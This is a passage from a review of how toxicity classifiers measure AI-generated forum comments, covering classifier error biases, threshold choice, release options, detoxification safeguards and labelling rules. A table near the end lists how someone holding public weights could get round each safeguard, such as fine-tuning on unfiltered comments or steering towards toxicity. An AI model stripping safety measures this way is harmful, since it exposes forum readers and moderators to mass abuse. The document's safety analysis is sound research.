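A good overall match with human ratings doesn't rule out such a bias. Joh and colleagues found reasonably strong correlations, 0.77 and 0.72, between human toxicity ratings and those of two small language models. But Yue and Vance prove that even ratings with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a clear fall in toxicity with depth to a clear rise, depending on where the few errors are.

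### When the same errors affect both sides

The best argument for using an imperfect classifier is that its errors partly cancel out in a comparison. Let p be the true share of toxic comments, s the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless comments that it flags by mistake. Then

flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same for human and generated comments, the difference between the two flag rates is

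(s − f) × (p for the model − p for people)

On the smaller Civil Comments sample, Haiku flagged 65% of toxic comments (s) and 18.8% of non-toxic ones (f). If 10% of human comments and 20% of a model's comments were toxic, Haiku would flag about 23% of the human comments and 28% of the model's. The model would still look more toxic, but its flagged rate would be only about a fifth higher, when its true rate is twice as high. If a scoring tool has the same error rates on human and model comments, and s is larger than f, its errors can make amplification hard to see but can't create it or turn it into attenuation.

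*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found such a shrunken difference between two kinds of Reddit forum, those where users argue for or against AI and general forums about AI. In the general forums, the classifier flagged 3.1% of posts where human raters marked 1.8%. The researchers corrected both groups with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which solves the flag-rate equation for p:

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

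This widened the gap, with the odds of a toxic post about 11 times as high in the polarised forums. Among only the posts that people had labelled, the odds were about 20 times as high. The scoring method therefore changed the size of the difference but not its direction.

The same kind of correction can make a result less accurate when error rates differ between groups. Haiku wrongly labels comments toxic more often deep in a thread than at the top. Correcting its result with a single pair of error rates raised the apparent increase in toxicity from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, even further from the slight fall that the crowd found. A fair comparison of people with a model needs separate estimates of s and f for each.

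### Classifiers on machine-written text

Perspective probably makes different errors on generated text than on human comments. It was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites, according to Gehman and colleagues, and it may incorrectly score text whose style differs from those comments.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested Perspective and seven other classifiers on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups. Six language models had written the texts, and people had labelled them as hateful or not. Perspective did much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's:

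| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, a combined measure of missed hate and false alarms (1 is perfect) | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Non-hateful texts classified correctly | 81.5% | 46.3% |
| Non-hateful texts containing profanity | 17% | 53% |

Perspective would flag about 185 of every 1,000 non-hateful texts like these from GPT-3.5, and about 537 of every 1,000 from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to harmless swearing, as in an emphatic compliment, and partly to GPT-4's less natural and more varied wording.

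These results probably overstate the problem for comment generators. Hate is narrower than toxicity, so Perspective may have correctly flagged some of the non-hateful texts as rude. Many of the texts also came from prompts designed to get around the models' refusals, which may have encouraged the swearing.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication with newer models, concluded that the original findings were slightly overestimated but held up overall. It used GPT-5 mini instead of human labellers, and the tool's errors again depended on which model wrote the text. On the original texts, its labels differed from the human ones for 6.2% of GPT-3.5's output but for 28.9% of the output of OPT, an older base model from Meta.

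Of these models, OPT is the most like a comment generator because it only learned to predict text. But people also found its output hard to judge. In the original study, the human labellers' agreement score was 0.61 for OPT and 0.95 for GPT-3.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of GPT-5 mini's apparent errors may therefore be cases where reasonable people differ.

Other evidence is more favourable to Perspective. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three of the researchers labelled a sample of texts that models had written about pictures. Adding Perspective as a fourth rater, with a threshold of 0.3, gave a very high kappa of 0.88. However, three of the six pairs among these raters are pairs of people. If the people agreed perfectly with each other, Perspective's agreement with them could have been as low as about 0.76 and the overall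 kappa would still have been 0.88.

Comment length can also bias the comparison. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from its published documentation. If people write comments longer than this and a model writes shorter ones, the model's comments will be scored in full, but an insult near the end of a human comment won't affect its score.

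None of these studies measured a classifier's errors on human and generated replies to the same posts, a comparison needed to evaluate a comment generator. People would have to label both sets without knowing which replies were generated. With about 435 harmless comments in each set, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the classifier's false-alarm rate were 10% on the model's comments and 5% on people's.

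### Veiled hostility and friendly swearing

Classifiers give a lot of weight to words that are usually rude. According to Detoxify's documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, profanity will score as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". For the same reason, politely worded hostility can get a low score.

In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), comments in a sexual harassment category had an average Perspective score of 21.9%, compared with 80% from human raters. The researchers wrote most of their test comments specifically to get low scores from Perspective, so the result shows how badly the tool can fail, but not how often it fails on a real forum.

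The difference was much smaller on tweets not designed to fool the tool. In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), explicitly misogynistic tweets had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.572, and implicitly misogynistic ones 0.493. The researchers call the score a poor predictor of misogyny, but it clearly wasn't low for all the implicitly misogynistic tweets.

Veiled hostility distorts the comparison only if it makes up a different share of people's hostile comments than of the model's. Suppose 10% of comments on each side are hostile, and a classifier catches 80% of open hostility and 20% of veiled hostility. If half of people's hostile comments are open but only a fifth of the model's are, the classifier will flag 5% of people's comments and 3.2% of the model's, making the model appear about a third less toxic. This could easily happen with a model whose earlier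 training taught it to avoid swearing but not prejudice.

Friendly swearing could push the result the other way if a model learned a forum's favourite swear words but used them more often than people do. There is little evidence on how common either problem is in comment generators. To measure this, people would need to label a sample of model and human comments for open hostility, veiled hostility and harmless profanity.

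### Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores

Researchers can defend almost any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 by citing earlier work. Comparing the accuracy of different thresholds doesn't always narrow the choice much. *Digital Guardians* reports that Perspective classified 77% to 81% of German newspaper comments correctly at the three thresholds tested.

Researchers could therefore choose a threshold that gives the result they want. If 12% of both human and generated comments score above 0.5, but 1% of human comments and 2% of generated ones score above 0.9, the same data can support a headline saying that the model reproduces human toxicity or one saying that it is twice as toxic as people. Both would be accurate if they stated the threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers often leave it out.

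Yue and Vance show how much the choice of threshold can change a result, using human comments. They measured how much the toxic share of an article's comments rises each time the number of comments doubles. At their usual settings, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments and gave a rise of 0.15 percentage points, while another classifier, IMSYPP, flagged 37.3% and gave a rise of 1.58. When both had to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the rises were 0.32 and 0.34, almost exactly the crowd's 0.32. There is no direct evidence here that anyone chose a threshold to make a comment generator look worse.

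This suggests that, before scoring a model's comments, researchers should have people label some of the human comments and set the classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of them as the labellers do. Comparing whole distributions of scores, as Ahmed and colleagues did, avoids having to choose a threshold but doesn't correct for the classifier making different errors on human and model comments.

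### Repeating the studies after Perspective closes

Until Perspective closes at the end of December, only people who already have access can use it to repeat an earlier study. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no help in moving to another tool.

Even people with access can't necessarily reproduce the old scores, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of toxic openings by 49%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test.

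This matters for any comparison that takes its human baseline from an older paper. For instance, someone might score GPT-4chan's saved posts this month and compare them with the 37% flag rate that researchers published for the board in 2020. If the newer classifier flags fewer of the same posts, the model could look less toxic than the board even if both were equally toxic. The human posts would need to be rescored with the newer classifier too.

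To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains only the scores and an identifier for each text, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can use the scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

They recommend that future work use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. Detoxify can partly meet this need because anyone can keep the same copy, which isn't possible with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

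If the researchers studying a comment generator saved both the human and the generated comments, a new classifier can score them all again. If they kept only the average Perspective scores, nobody will be able to tell whether a different tool would have given a different answer.

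## Whether and how to release a comment generator

Releasing a comment generator can do harm even if its comments are only as toxic as those it was trained on. Someone who comments on r/news writes a limited number of comments in one moderated forum. The operator of a model can generate as many as they want and post them on any site.

### The same flag rate at a hundred times the volume

**Example: from 1,000 comments to 100,000**

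A forum gets 1,000 comments a day, and 50 of them, or 5%, are toxic. Its moderators have time to remove 50 comments a day, so hardly anyone sees the toxic ones. Someone then adds 99,000 comments a day from a model with the same 5% flag rate. The forum's flag rate hasn't changed, but it now gets 5,000 toxic comments a day. The moderators still remove 50, which leaves 4,950 toxic comments up, or about 5% of those remaining, compared with none before.

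Generating comments in large numbers is easy. Ahmed and colleagues report that their ordinary r/news model wrote 1,500 comments in 9.28 seconds, and they ran all their experiments on single machines with eight graphics processors. At that speed, the model could write as many comments in just under an hour as their whole dataset contains, which is a year's worth of human comments. Posting them would take longer because sites limit how often an account can post.

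More toxic comments don't always mean that each reader sees more of them. If 5% of comments on an unmoderated forum are toxic and everyone reads 20 comments a day, the average reader sees one toxic comment a day, however many are posted. A larger volume does more damage when it takes up moderators' time or when the comments all go to one person. At the same 5% rate, a journalist whose replies rose from 100 to 10,000 would get 500 abusive ones instead of five.

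Where a model posts also matters. A model trained on /pol/, where 37% of human posts scored as toxic, could match that rate exactly and still be far more abusive than people on almost any other forum.

Even polite machine-written comments cause problems that a toxicity score doesn't measure, including extra work for moderators. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes these problems from experience as a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. A good answer takes time to write, but Reddit's voting system favours early ones, so fast machine-written text gets attention first. The moderators used to judge only expertise and now also have to judge whether the writer is human. They sometimes ban real people by mistake, and Gilbert reports that people who are falsely accused are often learning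 English or have disabilities.

### What people want comment generators for

Researchers use simulated discussions to study how people argue and to try out moderation rules before applying them to a real forum. They can also generate comments to test a moderation tool, or toxic examples to train a classifier, as ToxiGAN does. Ahmed and colleagues add that methods for producing varied text help with red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful output from a model to find its weaknesses.

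None of these uses requires posting comments publicly. A simulated forum has no human readers, and a classifier learns just as much from comments in a private file. Building a generator is therefore much easier to justify than using it on a real forum.

The benefits also depend on how well the model imitates people. If the generated comments are more openly abusive than human ones, a moderation tool could do well on them and badly on real comments. A detector trained on one generator's comments may learn patterns specific to that model and miss comments from other models. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their generated comments don't represent the views of any real community, even when they are worded as if they do, so they can't replace a survey of readers.

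### Two research teams' choices

One early generator was meant for the public. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Read, Attend and Comment*, trained a model on Chinese news comments and on comments from Yahoo News. They had noticed that people usually respond to one or two points in an article. Under a story about football rankings, for example, one reader asked why Brazil was third and another remarked on England's position. Their model therefore picks out some passages first and then writes a comment from those passages and the headline. If S is a set of passages, the probability of a comment is

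P(comment | article) = Σₛ P(S | article) × P(comment | headline, S)

This has the same form as the formula for Ahmed and colleagues' keyword model, with passages from the article in place of keywords.

Yang and colleagues, of Beihang University and Microsoft, raised the main ethical objection themselves. Readers expect news comments to come from people, so a person or organisation could use a model to fake public opinion on a large scale. The researchers replied that their own system would openly present its comments as the work of an entertaining chatbot, and that developers may need to monitor such systems and filter their output. They also argued that demonstrating the technique helps people understand its dangers.

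The promised label would cover only the system that Yang and colleagues run. Anyone else could build the model from the paper and leave the label out. Their argument about understanding the dangers is a reason to publish a description and some sample comments, but a weaker reason to publish a ready-to-use model. However, other researchers can't check a result properly without the data and code.

Ahmed and colleagues published their code and released their r/news dataset "exclusively for research use", after removing usernames, other identifying information and sensitive metadata. They acknowledge that people could use models like theirs to manipulate public opinion or run scams, but believe their method doesn't fundamentally raise this risk, because the best existing models are already so capable.

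That is convincing for the method, since anyone can ask a commercial chatbot for 15 different comments on an article, but less so for the data. Prompted models tend to be milder than people unless the prompt pushes them, and a commercial provider can close the account of someone who misuses its service. A model fine-tuned on r/news comments has neither limit. But the comments were already public on Reddit, so the release mainly saves a would-be abuser the work of collecting them and matching them to articles.

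The research-only condition probably deters companies and universities more than it deters anonymous trolls. Removing usernames only partly protects privacy, because someone could find a comment's author by searching for its exact words.

### Data, weights or a hosted service

A developer who wants to share a comment generator has three main options:

| What the developer releases | What other people can do | What the developer still controls |
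|---|---|---|
| Comment data | Train their own generators and classifiers, or measure a human baseline | Which comments to include, and the licence |
| Model weights | Generate unlimited comments, change any setting and fine-tune the model further | The licence |
| Hosted service | Generate comments within set limits | Access, volume, filters and records of use |

Data are the most useful release for comparing models with people. With the r/news test set, for example, researchers can score human comments alongside a new model's. Training a generator on the data takes some skill and computing power, which discourages casual users.

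Releasing the weights is best for studying the model itself, such as how its toxicity changes with temperature or steering. Weights are also the hardest to take back, as Hugging Face's late block on GPT-4chan downloads showed.

A hosted service is the only option that limits volume. If each account can generate 100 comments a day, generating 99,000 in a day requires 990 accounts, which the developer might notice. But researchers could not repeat earlier results if the developer changed the model or closed the service, a problem Perspective's users now have.

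Developers could also publish a fixed sample of, say, 10,000 generated comments together with the posts they answer. Other people could score the sample with any classifier, label it by hand and compare it with human replies, but they couldn't use it to generate more. This would usually be enough to find out whether a model is as toxic as its source.

### Cleaning the source and changing the training

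A developer can first try to make a generator less toxic before training, by removing toxic comments from the data. Cheruvu and colleagues tested this on the partly toxic chatbot data described earlier. To find toxic exchanges, they asked LLaMA-2-Chat, a safety-trained model, whether it was safe to write the next turn of the conversation. They counted an exchange as toxic if "no" was at least as probable as "yes". This classifier's average F1 score on their data was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for OpenAI's moderation endpoint and 0.70 for Perspective.

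Their defence, Optimus, goes further than filtering. It keeps the toxic message but replaces the toxic reply with a polite, sympathetic one written by a language model. After fine-tuning on the repaired data, it applies direct preference optimisation, with the polite reply preferred and the original toxic reply rejected.

The table shows how often LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to difficult messages after each treatment. The last column covers replies that agree with abuse, express prejudice or ignore signs of distress.

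| Training | Offensive replies | Other harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Partly toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged exchanges removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Flagged replies replaced, then preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Filtering alone left nearly half of the added toxicity in the first column and two thirds in the second. One likely reason is that filtering removes the toxic message along with the reply. The toxic messages that remain are mostly ones whose toxic replies the classifier missed, so the model still learns to give toxic replies to toxic messages. Replacing the reply gives the model an example of a polite answer to the same message.

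Optimus takes longer to run. For the data in the last column, fine-tuning took 2.49 hours on two graphics processors instead of 1.22, not counting the time to write the replacement replies. It also made the models somewhat worse at predicting harmless human replies, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For the offensive data, it was 4.27 after training on harmless data, 5.31 after training on partly toxic data and 6.22 with the full defence.

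Cheruvu and colleagues say that Optimus works even if the classifier misses 85% of one type of toxic exchange. This was broadly true for prejudice and for ignoring distress, where the overall toxic rate stayed close to the 13.1% for harmless data. But the rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of the most common type, replies that agreed with abuse.

Optimus did much better when hostile users tried to corrupt a chatbot that kept learning from its conversations, which is roughly what happened to Tay. Without a defence, 54.8% of the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were toxic. An earlier filter lowered this to 18.1%, and Optimus to 0.6%.

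A comment generator that answers every insult with sympathy, though, no longer imitates the forum, so it would be of little use for testing moderation or training a detector. Optimus suits developers who want a pleasant chatbot and have only forum data to train it on.

### Filtering the keywords before the comment

Ahmed and colleagues propose a safeguard for models that write keywords before writing a comment. A classifier would check the keywords, and the model would write the comment only if they passed. The researchers didn't test the idea.

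In the earlier invented example, where a tenth of the keywords were hostile and 9.8% of all comments were toxic, blocking every hostile keyword would lower the toxic share to 2%. Blocking half of them would lower it only to about 6.1%.

Hostile keywords may be hard to recognise, because a few words often give a comment's subject without its tone. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, the keywords "Serial killer, Code blue" stand for a comment that expresses sympathy for victims' families, yet a cautious filter might block them. The keywords "Cartel, Say", from another example, could lead to a joke or to an insult aimed at Mexicans.

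They say the filter takes little computation because it rejects a bad comment before the model has written it. But writing the keywords also takes time, and the keyword model needed 15.06 seconds for 1,500 comments, 62% longer than the ordinary one. If the filter blocked 5% of comments, it would recover only a small part of that extra time. The filter makes sense for someone who already uses keywords to get more variety, but it is a poor reason to start using them.

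To compare a keyword filter fairly with an ordinary output filter, researchers would set both to block the same share of comments, then have people label the comments each one let through.

### Steering the text and checking the result

A developer can also steer the model away from toxicity as it generates text. Inference-time intervention does this by changing the model's activations. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that instead changes the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the model) but not its words.

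Let X be the embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the text the model writes from them. Their method, TIDE, adds small random changes U₁ to U_N to the embeddings, has the model write a continuation for each and calculates

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the changes. The result g estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, so TIDE moves X a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this until the continuation scores below 0.5, for at most ten rounds.

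TIDE was tested on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts. It was compared with several other methods, including RAD, which uses a trained scoring model to lower the probability of tokens that lead to toxic text. GPT-2 Large wrote three continuations per opening.

| | No steering | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings with at least one continuation above 0.5 | 63.9% | 12.0% | 0.3% |
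| Mean toxicity score | 0.495 | 0.157 | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 4.13 | 5.50 | 5.53 |

TIDE's advantage over RAD is very large in the first row but modest in the second. One would expect this from a method that uses Perspective to search for text scoring below 0.5 and is then tested on whether Perspective scores its text above 0.5. But the improvement isn't only an effect of the test. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the text with Detoxify instead, TIDE's text was still less toxic than the other methods' text at a similar perplexity.

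TIDE took up to about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. If 5% of 1,500 comments needed TIDE, running it on them one after another would add about 11 minutes to a job that otherwise takes 9 seconds. Throwing those comments away and generating new ones would probably be quicker.

The last safeguard is a classifier that scores each finished comment, with the program withholding the ones it flags. It works with any model, but its errors matter more as the volume grows. If 5,000 of 100,000 generated comments were toxic, a filter with the error rates that Yue and Vance found for Claude Haiku on human comments would let 1,750 toxic ones through and block nearly 18,000 harmless ones. The forum in the first example would still get 35 times as many toxic comments from the model as it used to get from people.

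### Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

Some of these safeguards change the weights, so they remain after someone downloads the model. The others are separate programs that a user can leave out.

| Safeguard | Part of the weights? | How someone with the weights could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the source | Yes | Fine-tune the model on unfiltered comments |
| Optimus | Yes | Fine-tune the model on unfiltered comments |
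| Filtering the keywords | No | Skip the filter |
| Steering | No | Leave it out or steer towards toxicity |
| Classifying the output | No | Publish everything the model writes |

Fine-tuning the model again would take little time. Cheruvu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 exchanges without their defence in 1.22 hours. Some protection could also be lost by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data made five of the six models in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment more toxic. Cheruvu and colleagues assume that the developer controls both the training and the program that generates text, so their results don't show how long Optimus would keep working if other people controlled them.

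A keyword model could be easier to misuse than an ordinary one once its weights are public. A user could enter keywords, such as a person's name and an accusation, and have the model turn them into hundreds of natural-sounding comments. Kilcher defended GPT-4chan partly by arguing that it was hard to aim at a target, but a keyword model would be easier to aim.

### Labels on machine-written comments

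Readers would not learn from any of these safeguards that a machine wrote a comment. Article 50 of the EU AI Act now covers this kind of disclosure. The table summarises the duties that matter most for comments, based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider supplies an AI system, and a deployer uses one.

| Who | What they must do | Main exception |
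|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems meant to interact directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
| Providers of systems that generate text | Mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as is technically feasible | The system only helps with standard editing |
| Deployers who publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated the text | A person has reviewed it, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

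People must get this information clearly, at the latest when they first interact with the system or see the text.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, a grace period that is now over. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the other transparency duties had no grace period. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

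A bot that replies to people on a forum seems to fall under the first duty. The third duty is harder to apply. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as matters of public interest, and many comments on news stories are about these subjects. But it is doubtful whether a joke or an insult about a politician has the purpose of informing the public. A comment also needs no label if someone reads it and takes editorial responsibility for it, though nobody could properly review 100 comments a second.

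Marking short comments as machine-written is difficult. Software needs a fair amount of text to reliably detect a hidden pattern in word choice, and information attached to a file is lost when someone pastes the text into a comment box. If a separate program adds the mark, people who run the model themselves can leave that program out.

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced rules for accounts in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an [App] label, and developers can register their bots to receive it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit also plans to check that some users are human without making them reveal who they are.

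Social Media Today quoted Huffman as saying that users who see the label for automated accounts will know they are dealing with a machine. An unlabelled account may still belong to a bot that nobody has registered or caught. A person could also paste a model's comments into an ordinary account, which the label may not cover.

X is stricter about replies. Its *Developer Agreement* requires developers to get approval before they launch a bot that posts AI-generated replies, and even an approved bot can't pose as a human. The approval step lets X ask how toxic the replies are before anyone sees them, whereas a label only tells readers what kind of account posted them.
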